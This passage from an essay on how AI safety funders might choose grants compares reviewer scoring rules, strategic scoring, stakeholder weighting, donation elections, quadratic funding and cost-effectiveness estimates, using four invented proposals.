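| 3 | D, A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | A, B, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A, B, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Project A wins again under the Borda count. An advantage of this rule is that strict and lenient reviewers hand out the same number of points. But it ignores how far apart a reviewer's scores are, so reviewer 5 would have the same effect on project C with a −5 as with a −1.

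The Borda count can also change its winner when someone submits a project similar to an existing one. Suppose another team sends in B2, a slightly worse version of B, and every reviewer ranks it just below B. All five reviewers now give B an extra point for beating B2, but only the three who prefer A to B give A an extra point. B rises from 9 points to 14 and A from 10 to 13, so B wins, although no reviewer has changed their mind about either project.

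This also changes which projects get funded. A funder with $600,000 that goes down the original list, skipping what it can't afford, would fund A and D. If B2 costs $300,000, like B, the same funder would now spend its whole budget on B and B2, two versions of one project.

Funders are most likely to run into this in popular areas. A call for proposals might attract five teams with similar plans for capability evaluations and only one that wants to protect model weights. Under a Borda count, the best of the five gains a point from every reviewer for each of the four weaker versions. An applicant could exploit the rule by submitting a second, slightly worse version of their project. The funder could limit each team to one proposal, but that wouldn't help when five teams independently have the same idea.

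Counting only first choices can have the opposite effect, because similar proposals split the votes between them. Under that rule, A and C would tie with two first choices each. If a near-copy of C were submitted and reviewer 2 slightly preferred it to the original, C would fall to one first choice and A would win.

Averaging scores avoids both problems as long as reviewers score each proposal on its own merits, because adding B2 gives them no reason to change their scores for A or B. But B2 might well average 2.6 and clear the threshold alongside B. A funder could avoid this by grouping similar proposals, asking reviewers to choose the best in each group, and then comparing the winners. Staff would have to decide which proposals are similar, and they might mistakenly group two that test for the same danger by such different methods that the funder would want both.

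### Scoring to win

Reviewer 1 prefers B to A, but A has the higher mean. If reviewer 1 gives A a −5 instead of an honest 3, A's mean falls from 3.0 to 1.4, well below the threshold, and B comes first. Reviewer 1 has then overruled the other four reviewers, who all gave A a 3.

On this scale, one of five reviewers can move a mean by up to 2 points, more than the gap between first and last place. The reviewer might not feel dishonest, because someone who believes the field already spends too much on monitoring could see a −5 as a fair protest.

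Strategic behaviour among peer reviewers is a practical concern, and *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) cites several papers on it. ALMA's reviewers have an obvious motive for it because they are also applicants competing for the same telescope time. Safety funders recruit reviewers from a small field, so they may face the same problem.

Medians offer some protection against false scores. Reviewer 1's −5 would leave A's median at 3. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves that a reviewer can't bring a median closer to their honest score by giving a false one. If the honest score is below the median, lowering it changes nothing, and raising it past the median can only move the median further from it.

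The proof assumes that reviewers want the final score to match their own opinion. A reviewer who just wants a project to win can still change the result by scoring dishonestly. For example, if reviewer 5 thinks B deserves a 2 but gives it a 5 because a friend is on the team, B's median rises from 2 to 4 and passes A's.

Medians also hide strong warnings. C's median is 1 whether reviewer 5 gives it −1 or −5, so a lone reviewer who noticed a serious danger couldn't affect the result.

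A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. It would also keep A at 3.0 after reviewer 1's −5. But a reviewer can influence the result even with a score the funder drops. If reviewer 5 gives B a 5, the funder drops the 5 and counts a 4 that it would otherwise have dropped, so B's trimmed mean rises from 2.67 to 3.33. The ordinary mean would have risen slightly less, from 2.8 to 3.4.

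Trimming can also remove the best-informed opinion. D's trimmed mean is 1.0 because the funder drops reviewer 3's score of 4. On a panel of three or four, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, since only the middle one or two scores are left.

Some evidence suggests that trimming makes people score more honestly. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) studied 29,383 scores from halfpipe skiing competitions, whose organisers began dropping the highest and lowest scores in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards they gave 0.125 points more, which was too little to distinguish from no favouritism.

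The 66% drop in measured bias wasn't statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The panels also grew from five judges to six, but Krumer and colleagues calculate that the extra judge could account for at most a 20% reduction.

Funders can also *standardise* scores by subtracting each reviewer's average and dividing by that reviewer's standard deviation. This corrects for reviewers who are unusually strict or who use extreme numbers, but it only partly solves the problem of reviewer 1. After standardising, A leads B by 0.53 to 0.30 with honest scores, but B leads A by 0.34 to 0.24 with the −5.

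Standardising scores has drawbacks too. A reviewer who happens to receive several excellent proposals will look lenient, so the funder will mark all of them down. Standardising also removes the original zero point, so the funder can't tell from a low score whether the reviewer thought a project was weak or harmful.

Another defence is to disclose who gave which score. Reviewer 1 might hesitate to give A a −5 if everyone could see it next to four 3s. However, the ski judges' names and scores were public before trimming began, and the judges still favoured their compatriots. Disclosure may also make honest reviewers timid, because in a small field a reviewer who gives C a −1 may need a job reference from its author next year. A funder could instead ask for a written explanation of any score far from the panel's median, and show the explanation only to the person running the round.

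The Animal Welfare Fund, which has used the same scale, doesn't let managers score proposals in which they have a conflict of interest. This rule would stop reviewer 5 from helping a friend, but it wouldn't stop reviewer 1, who strongly prefers B without having a conflict of interest.

### What Arrow and Gibbard proved

Voting theorists have known for decades that no rule can avoid every fault of this kind. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He set four conditions:

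- The method produces a complete and consistent group ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that no method can satisfy all four conditions. The Borda count fails the third, which is why adding B2 could reverse the order of A and B.

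His theorem doesn't apply directly to panels that give scores, because scores contain information that rankings lack. Averaging scores can satisfy equivalent versions of all four conditions, but it assumes that a 4 from one reviewer means the same as a 4 from another, which is often doubtful. It also satisfies the third condition only if reviewers score each proposal without comparing it to the others. A reviewer who lowers A's score after reading B2, because A now seems ordinary, violates that condition. Standardising scores also violates it, because each reviewer's average and standard deviation depend on every proposal they read.

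In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a result that does cover scores. In any voting procedure that doesn't involve chance and has at least three possible outcomes, either one person can dictate the outcome or someone will sometimes need to guess how the others will vote to know their own best vote. A panel therefore can't guarantee that honest scoring is always every reviewer's best strategy. Switching from means to medians changes who can gain by giving false scores, and when, but it can't remove the possibility. The proof about medians avoids this problem by assuming that reviewers have only certain kinds of preferences.

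Gibbard's theorem doesn't imply that all voting rules are equally bad, because it doesn't cover how often reviewers get a chance to manipulate a vote, how easily they would notice it, or whether they would take it. The theorem also has exceptions. A yes-or-no vote on one proposal has only two outcomes, so a reviewer who cares only about that proposal has no reason to lie. When several proposals compete for the same budget, there are more than two outcomes, and reviewers may again have a reason to lie.

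Procedures that use chance can also leave reviewers with no reason to lie. For example, a funder could pick one of its five reviewers at random and fund that person's favourite. But the funder would then ignore the other four, and A and C would each have a 40% chance of winning, while D would have 20%.

### When averaging is the right rule

Averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Two reviewers gave proposal C the highest possible score, but it finished a full point behind proposal A, which nobody scored above 3. Whether this is a fault depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

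If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging their scores partly cancels the errors out, so the mean is a better guide to a project's quality than one reviewer's score. The highest score is an especially poor guide because it tends to come from the reviewer who most overrated the project, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone who overrated it badly.

Averaging also makes sense when a project might do harm. Suppose reviewer 5 gave C a −1 because the theory might help developers build more capable systems before anyone can control them. A funder should want that opinion to count, but it wouldn't if only the highest score mattered. The Long-Term Future Fund said it would never fund a project it believed to be harmful on balance, however much money it raised. Averaging alone isn't enough to follow such a policy, because four scores of 5 and one of −5 still average 3.0. A cautious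 funder should find out why a reviewer gave a strongly negative score before it looks at the average.

Averaging works badly when one reviewer knows something that the others don't. Suppose reviewer 3 is the panel's only security specialist and gives D a 4 because its team has found a serious weakness in how developers store their models. The others don't understand the problem and each give it a 1. With equal weights, D averages 1.6 and has no chance of being funded.

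Statisticians combine estimates of different quality by weighting each one by the inverse of its error variance. If reviewer 3's typical error on D is half as large as everyone else's, reviewer 3 should count four times as much. D's score would then be:

(4 × 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 4) = 2.5

That is just enough to reach the threshold. But it is hard to know whose errors are smaller, because a well-informed reviewer and an overconfident one can give the same score. A simpler solution is to let reviewers leave a proposal blank when they don't know enough to judge it. If the other four had done so, D would have averaged 4, but that average would have been based on only one reviewer's score.

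Discussion can help too, if the panel discusses the right proposals. AWF managers approved the proposals with the best averages, rejected those with the worst, and mainly discussed those with averages near 2.5, unless someone wanted to argue for or against another. Under that procedure, reviewer 3 would have to speak up for D, because the panel wouldn't choose to discuss it based on its average.

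### Giving one reviewer an override

Some funders let a single supporter overrule the panel. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has run a programme in which each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal per round, an option often called a *golden ticket*. The US National Science Foundation proposes trials of the idea in its 2027 budget request. The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes further by allocating a separate part of its budget according to each evaluator's judgments.

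*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the reasoning behind such overrides on 10,625 papers rejected by a large machine learning conference. To find papers with a single enthusiastic supporter, one rule ranked them by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the mean score and the number of reviewers. Among the four invented proposals, D has a gap of 3 points before adjustment, and the other three have no gap.

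Wang then compared later citations of the rejected papers that each rule would have accepted. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, those with the best mean scores would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations, on average, than those with one enthusiastic supporter. The papers with one supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random. Ranking by the highest score also beat a random draw, but a high top score gave no clear advantage once Wang accounted for the mean.

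This is fairly strong evidence that a funder shouldn't treat every lone high score as a sign of hidden merit. It is weaker evidence against golden tickets, because a reviewer with only one ticket would probably save it for a project they knew well, whereas Wang's rule treated every unusually generous score alike. The test also relied on finished papers and citations, so it has the same limits as the NeurIPS experiments.

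Rejected proposals have support from a minority of reviewers often enough that a funder would have to limit the number of tickets it gives out. Wang found that in four sections of a Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) found in *Choose Your Moments* that scientists typically prefer to fund projects that divide reviewers more, rather than considering only the average score. This preference was strongest among scientists with the most expertise in the subject, and it weakened as budgets got tighter. Carson and colleagues estimate that taking the preference into account would change marginal funding decisions for about 10% of projects in a process like NIH's. The study does not show whether the divisive projects would turn out better.

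### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that reviewers make different ones. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, a panel of n reviewers is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to about 1.9. Adding more reviewers can never raise that number above two. The same problem can affect a vote open to a whole community if most voters get their opinions from the same few writers.

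Safety reviewers could easily make correlated errors, because many trained in the same programmes, read the same forums and rely on the same forecasts of AI progress. If a popular forecast is wrong, a panel that relies on it may misjudge every long project in the same direction.

Reviewers 1 and 2 gave matching scores on each of the four proposals. If they reached those scores separately and for different reasons, C has two strong supporters. But if they had both just read the same essay about the neglect of alignment theory, the funder has only one independent opinion from them. Counting them as a single reviewer would lower B's mean to 2.5, exactly on the threshold, and put D ahead of C, by 1.75 to 1.25.

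The funder can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because two reviewers who are both correct will also agree. It would have to ask each reviewer what they based their judgment on. To get more information from the same number of reviewers, it could replace reviewer 2 with someone from another field, even someone slightly less expert.

Using more than four reviewers may bring little benefit. Wang cites a study of 1,561 reviews of 280 grant applications, in which average scores predicted the funding board's decisions much better than individual scores did, but adding reviewers beyond four brought no material gain. However, the study tested whether reviews predicted the board's choices, and the board may have chosen badly.

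### Whether panels penalise new ideas

Reviewers might share a bias against unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. A little novelty improved a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower than the rest.

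Reviewers also scored proposals close to their own expertise about one point lower on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. If security specialists do the same, reviewer 3's 4 for D is more impressive than it looks. A funder could also put an area at a disadvantage by finding reviewers who know it better. Standardising wouldn't fully correct for this, because reviewers are harsher only on proposals near their own field.

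The low scores for novel proposals may have been fair. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for many features of the proposals and their authors, but couldn't rule out that highly novel projects have worse prospects on average.

Later research mostly finds a penalty, but the results depend on what researchers measure. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2021 study of a Swiss programme that found scientists with more novel work got lower ratings and were less likely to win grants. It also describes a 2022 study that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council.

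Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied which grants won renewal across 103,164 NIH grant cycles. They measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their earlier work and whether the results were extreme successes or failures. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. Grants for more novel work, however, were renewed more often. Reviewers may therefore welcome new topics but mark down plans that could easily fail.

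Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only projects that NIH had already funded, so they may have underestimated the penalty. But some of the grants they counted as risky had produced little, and a panel might reasonably decline to renew those.

A funder can't reliably find novel proposals by looking for divided scores. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally over novel and conventional papers. A different voting rule wouldn't help either if every reviewer marks unfamiliar work down, because the mean, the median and the highest score would all be lower. If the funder suspects this has happened to C, it could ask reviewers to estimate separately how likely the theory is to work and how valuable it would be if it did. A reviewer who gave C a 0 because it would probably fail might still think its success would be worth more than anything else on the list.

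## Input from donors, affected groups and the wider community

Experts in one field can make the same mistakes, so a funder may also want to ask people outside it, including donors, people who would be harmed if an AI system caused a disaster, and people who would use the results. For example, a regulator whose job is to read capability evaluations may know better than an academic reviewer whether proposal B's tests would change any decisions.

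Most of these people can judge what the funder should value, even though they can't judge whether the mathematics in proposal C is likely to work. For example, they can judge whether preventing an unlikely catastrophe should come before preventing smaller harms that are almost certain. Machine learning experts know more about the probabilities, but they have no special authority on that choice.

### Letting outsiders set the weights

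The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a method in which experts score research options against set criteria, a wider group decides how much each criterion counts, and the organisers combine the scores and weights. More than 200 published studies have used the method, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*.

*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* (Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues, 2011) describes a priority-setting exercise with four stages. The World Health Organization first defined the aim, which was to reduce deaths quickly. Researchers then proposed more than 500 ideas, merged them into 158 questions, and scored each question on five criteria: whether a study could answer it, whether the results would be effective, whether health systems could deliver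 and afford them, how many deaths they could prevent, and whether they would reduce inequity. The organisers weighted the criteria using a separate survey of other stakeholders. Finally, they calculated the weighted scores and how far the researchers agreed.

Stakeholders usually set the weights by ranking the criteria from 1 (most important) to 5. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, give the conversion:

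weight = 3.0 ÷ mean rank

The 3.0 is the mean rank each criterion would get if people valued all five equally. A criterion with a mean rank of 2.47 therefore gets a weight of 1.21, or 21% more than it would with equal weights. The score for each research option is then:

priority score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) ÷ 5

As before, w is a weight and s is a score, here a percentage. Experts typically answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and the organisers average the answers.

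Suppose a safety funder uses three criteria: importance, tractability and fairness, meaning how widely people would share the benefits. With three criteria, the neutral mean rank is 2.0. If a stakeholder group gives importance a mean rank of 1.6, fairness 2.0 and tractability 2.4, dividing 2.0 by each mean rank gives weights of 1.25, 1.00 and 0.83.

| Proposal | Importance | Tractability | Fairness | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
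|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitoring agents | 70 | 80 | 50 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| B: capability evaluations | 65 | 90 | 60 | **71.7** | 72.1 |
| C: alignment theory | 80 | 40 | 70 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| D: protecting weights | 75 | 60 | 75 | 70.0 | **72.9** |

The stakeholders have put D ahead of B without reading either proposal. They could also set minimum scores, but Yoshida and colleagues found that groups rarely did. Those that did typically chose minimums of 25% to 30%, which almost every idea passed.

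Other organisers ask stakeholders to divide 100 points among the criteria, as in *Application of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) methodology*, which covers cholera research. Unlike a ranking, the points show how much more a stakeholder cares about one criterion than another.

### How much the weights change

So far, stakeholders' weights have barely changed the results of CHNRI exercises. Of the 50 exercises that Yoshida and colleagues reviewed, only 12 involved stakeholders, and five of those reused weights from a single survey. Weighting did not change which 20 options ranked highest in a South African exercise on child health, or which 15 ranked highest in an Indian one on diseases that spread from animals.

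More recent exercises had similar results. For *Setting national research priorities for difficult-to-treat depression in the UK between 2021-2026* (2022), Chapman, Browning and colleagues asked 25 people, mostly patients and carers, to rank five criteria. Effectiveness received more than twice the weight of answerability, yet the weights changed only one of the top 15 questions. In Japan, Yamaguchi, Nishihara and colleagues found the same top five with and without weights in *Priority setting for the implementation of effective interventions for cancer prevention* (2026).

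Weighting can still change the order of individual questions. In the depression exercise, a question about the metabolic effects of long-term antidepressants scored 82.3 before weighting, ahead of one about support workers who help with debt or relationship problems, at 80.4. After weighting based on 25 survey responses, the question about support workers led by 81.0 to 80.1. A funder who could afford only one of these studies would therefore have chosen differently.

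The lists probably stay so stable because the best options score well on nearly every criterion. The top depression question was among the top five on four of the five criteria. Weights matter more when proposals have opposite strengths, as B and D do in the example above. AI safety may have more of these cases, since respondents to the IAPS survey rated several areas of security research high on importance and low on tractability. The health results may therefore understate how much outside weights would matter to a safety funder.

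Organisers can also limit the public's influence before anyone weights the criteria. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked a panel of patients and members of the public to rank nine criteria. The panel put visible benefits second and reducing disparities third, while researchers put them seventh and eighth. The organisers then cut the list to four criteria, partly to keep the survey short, and dropped visible benefits. The pneumonia exercise similarly had a deadline of 2015 that the public's weights couldn't change. Of the 30 lowest-ranked questions, 20 proposed entirely new treatments or other interventions, and these ranked low mainly because experts doubted they could help by then.

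### Who counts as a stakeholder

A funder's choice of which stakeholders to consult partly determines the priorities they report. Yoshida and colleagues describe three surveys from 2006 that asked about the same five criteria. Members of an international priority-setting network gave the most weight to reducing disease, people at a child health conference cared most about whether health systems could deliver the results, and a South African group put equity first.

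A larger sample doesn't necessarily fix this. For *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level* (2019), Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues surveyed 1,051 people from 73 countries through a website that pays for small online tasks. Opinions differed between regions on 13 of the 15 criteria, and between people with and without a health background on 11. But about two-thirds of the respondents were men, the average age was 32, and only 32 respondents lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

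AI safety funders would find it even harder than medical funders to choose whom to consult. Almost anyone could be a victim of an AI catastrophe, so no group corresponds closely to patients with a disease, and people not yet born can't be surveyed. A funder could reasonably ask a cross-section of the public about values, and separately ask regulators and security staff whether they would use the research. Averaging both groups' answers together would hide which kind of knowledge the result came from.

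### Agreeing a list by discussion

The James Lind Alliance, which also works in health research, gives patients a say in the research questions themselves. In its partnerships, patients, carers and clinicians submit questions, and the organisers merge similar ones and remove any that existing research has answered. The same groups then vote in a survey, and the 25 to 30 most popular questions typically go to a workshop, according to *Ideometrics*. Participants discuss these until they agree on a top ten.

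Discussion lets people explain things that a ranking of criteria can't record. A patient might say that a treatment works but is too exhausting to continue, which might change a clinician's mind. But a confident speaker can sway the group, and the agreed list, unlike CHNRI scores, can't be recalculated afterwards with different weights.

Patients seem to want different research. Wazny and colleagues cite a comparison in which research done without patients' input was much more likely to focus on drugs than the priorities from James Lind Alliance partnerships were. The comparison doesn't show that patients' priorities lead to better health. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, point out that most publications report what a partnership decided but say little about how well the method worked.

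*Sickle cell disease* reports that a partnership is also expensive and takes more than a year. It describes a one-day version with 28 delegates that sought only patients' views. A small safety fund probably couldn't afford the full process.

The published selection procedures of the Alignment Project and the Long-Term Future Fund include neither method, though another AI safety funder may have tried one. The IAPS survey is similar to the expert half of CHNRI. A funder could add the other half cheaply by asking a wider group to weight importance and tractability, then applying those weights to the published scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in other values by giving groups concerned with fairness and freedom their own budgets.

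### Donation elections

Some community funds let people vote on who gets the money. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, ran a *donation election* each year from 2023 to 2025. AI safety organisations competed on the same ballot as animal and global health charities, but no organisation devoted to AI safety has won.

In 2023, 341 users decided how to divide $34,856. Each voter spread points among the candidates. The organisers removed the candidate with the fewest points, gave its supporters' remaining choices more weight, and repeated this until three candidates were left. The Long-Term Future Fund started second with 10% of all points, ahead of two of the eventual winners, but it was the last candidate eliminated and received nothing. The three winners got between $10,657 and $12,848 each.

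The 2024 donation election used ranked ballots and attracted 485 voters. The organisers counted each voter's top remaining choice, removed the candidate with the fewest votes, and repeated this until three remained. According to *2024 donation election results* (2024), Pause AI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, lost despite having 43 first-choice votes, more than two of the three winners, which had 36 and 32. Only 166 voters ranked Pause AI US, compared with about 250 for each winner. It was also the most common last choice among the 44 people who ranked every candidate, although only ten of them put it last.

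One critic objected that this way of counting ignores voters' lower choices until their favourite is out, so it can eliminate a candidate that most voters like. For that year's vote, a count that used every preference produced the same three winners in a different order.

In *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, Tremlett (2025) reports that turnout fell to 314 voters and that the three winners shared about $15,200. That would have paid for less than a tenth of proposal D. Only 44 people had donated, so most voters were deciding where other people's money went.

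A candidate may gain more from the publicity than from winning. The organisers estimated in *giving season 2025 announcement* (2025) that posting on the forum during the previous giving season had raised $130,000 to $150,000 for organisations. Such publicity could help a small safety project with no realistic chance of finishing in the top three.

### Quadratic funding

Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, ran a round called *EA Community Choice* in 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Participants received money to give away, with bonuses for various kinds of involvement in the effective altruism community. Manifund then used *quadratic funding* to distribute matching money. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes how one couple allocated $600.

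Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). It sets a project's total funding by taking the square root of each donation, adding the roots together and squaring the sum:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's donation, and the matching pool pays the difference between the total and what people gave. If one donor gives $100, the total is $100 and the pool pays nothing. If four donors give $25 each, the total is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, and the pool pays $300. The rule therefore rewards projects with many supporters.

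The economic argument starts from the fact that people give too little to projects that benefit everyone, because each donor counts only their own share of the benefit. If S is the sum of the square roots of the donations, the project receives S² in total. When someone who has given c adds one more dollar, that total rises by about S ÷ √c. A self-interested donor keeps giving until another dollar brings them only a dollar of benefit. At that point, each extra dollar the project receives is worth √c ÷ S to them. Adding this up across all the donors gives S ÷ S, or 1, so the last dollar spent on the project is worth a dollar to the donors as a group, which is where funding should stop.

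This argument assumes that donors act independently and want the benefits for themselves, but many people who give to AI safety want to protect others. If ten donors all care about the same potential victims, the rule counts their concern as ten separate benefits and pays too much. The proof is therefore a weak reason for a safety funder to adopt quadratic funding, though the funder might still want to reward broad support.

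The formula can also require far more matching money than a funder has. Funders usually cap the pool, and can divide it in proportion to the match each project would have received without the cap. Suppose the four proposals raise small donations and share a pool of $33,750.

| Proposal | Donations | Amount raised | Match without a cap | Match from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of $2,500 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
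| B | 25 of $100 | $2,500 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| C | 1 of $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| D | 100 of $25 | $2,500 | $247,500 | $24,750 |

D raised a quarter as much as A but gets more than eight times the match. Popular projects also gain more from each new donor. Another donor giving $25 would bring D about $131 more from the pool, all of it taken from A and B, whereas the first $25 given to a new project would attract no match.

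### False accounts and private deals

Someone who controls four accounts can split $100 between them and get the same $400 total as four real donors. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) explains that a limited pool makes such cheating less profitable. With the capped pool above, splitting $100 four ways for a new project would bring in about $30 of matching money instead of $300. But the cheat could open more accounts, and with 40 they would get about $386.

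Funders therefore need to check who is giving, whether by verifying identities, admitting only people they already know, or excluding new accounts. The EA Forum's 2025 donation election accepted votes only from people who had joined the forum before the organisers announced it, according to *Donation Election (2025)* (EA Forum, 2025). This rule stops people from voting with accounts they create after hearing about the money, but not with several accounts they already had.

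Real people can also cooperate to get around the rule. If the leaders of two projects each have $100, and each gives $50 to both projects, each project's total is $200 instead of $100. This also works in *quadratic voting*, where each person's votes for a project equal the square root of the points they give it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two voters who trade support this way can each increase their voting power by a factor of √2, or about 41%, even when nobody can open a second account. A funder could reduce the match for people who repeatedly support the same projects, but this would also penalise people who honestly agree.

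### Crowds compared with closed groups

One problem with community votes, even when nobody cheats, is that voters often reward organisations they have heard of. The matching payments listed in Manifund's *EA Community Choice* include $2,566 for 80,000 Hours, a well-known careers charity, and $96 for a project that tested messages about existential risk from AI. The larger payment may have been justified, but a new project with few followers would have struggled to get as much even if its work was better.

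Campaigning can persuade voters without informing them, though it can also inform them. In 2023, about a third of the forum's voters said that the season's discussions had changed their donation priorities at least a little, and many of those who explained their votes mentioned one fundraising post by Rethink Priorities, which won. The team behind proposal C might lose such a contest because its work is hard to explain in a post.

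Voters may also overlook how much good additional money would do. Tremlett reports that the Shrimp Welfare Project, which tied for second in 2025, had no current funding gap because existing donors were expected to cover its core plans, though it had ideas for ambitious new projects that could use $5 million to $10 million. The Against Malaria Foundation, which had a gap of $462 million, won the same $4,260. A professional grantmaker would have asked what each charity could do with another $4,260, and probably wouldn't have given them equal sums.

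Organised groups are harder to deal with. *Donation Election 2025* (2025) allowed tactical voting and encouraged people to write posts for their favourite candidates and share the election on social media. But it warned that "vote brigading", which generally means organising a group to swing a vote, could lead to a ban. The line between brigading and sharing a link with sympathetic friends is hard to draw.

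Closed expert groups are prone to favouritism and shared blind spots, which a crowd can sometimes correct. In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin compared crowd-chosen grants to projects around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum with grants made by the Ethereum Foundation. The foundation had overwhelmingly funded technology, while the crowd ranked an education and community site second. He concluded that the foundation had undervalued such work. But Buterin helped invent quadratic funding, the method used in the round, and he judged the crowd's choices by whether he agreed with them.

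Donation elections are weak evidence of how an open vote would work with a large budget, because few people would organise a bloc to win a share of $15,000. If a funder put Open Philanthropy's $40 million to an open vote, applicants would have good reason to hire campaign staff, and a bloc of a few hundred voters could decide where most of the money went. Expert panels also face more lobbying as budgets grow, but applicants can't add members to a panel as they can recruit voters to an election.

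A large funder could avoid much of this by choosing the participants itself. Yoshida and colleagues suggest 500 to 1,000 people for a national exercise. Organisers would decide which kinds of people they need, then find someone who fits each description. A safety funder could ask such a group to weight the criteria and have experts score the proposals, so participants wouldn't have to know whether C's theory is sound. Applicants would also have no list of voters to campaign to.

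## Estimating value per dollar

Some evaluators try to estimate how much good a project would do per dollar. They do so because a reviewer who gives one proposal a 4 and another a 2 isn't claiming that the first would do twice as much good, and because the scores may ignore cost. Accurate estimates would let a funder compare a $50,000 project with a $5 million one, or alignment theory with computer security, and tell when the next grant was no longer worth making.

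### Multiplying the factors

A simple estimate for a safety project multiplies four guesses and divides by the price:

value per dollar = chance of success × chance of use × risk reduced × share due to the grant ÷ cost

The chance of success is the probability that the team produces what it promised, and the chance of use is the probability that a developer or government then adopts it. Risk reduced is how much adoption would lower the probability of a catastrophe. The share due to the grant is the fraction of the benefit that would not have occurred without it.

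Suppose a funder makes these guesses about the four invented proposals, measuring risk in chances in a million.

| Proposal | Chance of success | Chance of use | Risk reduced if used | Share due to the grant | Cost | Risk reduced per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitoring agents | 50% | 40% | 20 | 40% | $400,000 | 4.0 |
| B: capability evaluations | 80% | 30% | 10 | 25% | $300,000 | 2.0 |
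| C: alignment theory | 5% | 50% | 100 | 60% | $300,000 | **5.0** |
| D: protecting weights | 60% | 50% | 5 | 40% | $200,000 | 3.0 |

For A, 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 × 0.4 = 1.6 chances in a million, and dividing by its cost of $0.4 million gives 4.0 per million dollars. C ranks first even though it would fail 19 times out of 20, and the case for hits-based giving rests on results like this. A funder with $600,000 that went down this list, skipping projects it couldn't afford, would fund C and D.

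The funder could also compare each estimate with a fixed bar. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* gives 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar as the median of the bars for existential risk that its author had collected. That is about 0.22 in the units of the table, so even B's estimate is nine times the bar. Such a large margin should make the funder suspicious of the guesses. Nobody can check whether A's tools would lower the risk by 20 in a million or by 0.2, and both numbers look reasonable.

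Small errors compound when the funder multiplies the four guesses. An applicant who is 20% too generous on each guess roughly doubles the result. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three, and all four are too high by that much, the result is 81 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, but the result is still typically wrong by a factor of nine. A's true value could then easily be 0.4 or 36, while the best and worst proposals in the table differ by a factor of only 2.5.

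Some errors do less damage because they affect every project equally. If the funder has overestimated the total danger from AI tenfold, all four results are ten times too high, but their order doesn't change. So a funder that only wants to choose among projects may do better to estimate how many times more valuable one is than another.

### Asking how many times better

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six people to compare the value of nine grants. The participants were friends or colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who knew something about AI safety, including Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and Ozzie Gooen. The grants included research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, a fellowship programme and a series of policy seminars.

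Sempere asked for the counterfactual value of each grant, judged with hindsight. Participants gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of being right, such as "grant X is 2 to 10 times as valuable as grant Y". They spent about two to three hours each and used several methods:

- In an app, they compared the grants in pairs.
- In a separate exercise, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.
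- They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
- They discussed the grants for an hour, then divided about 100 units of value among them.

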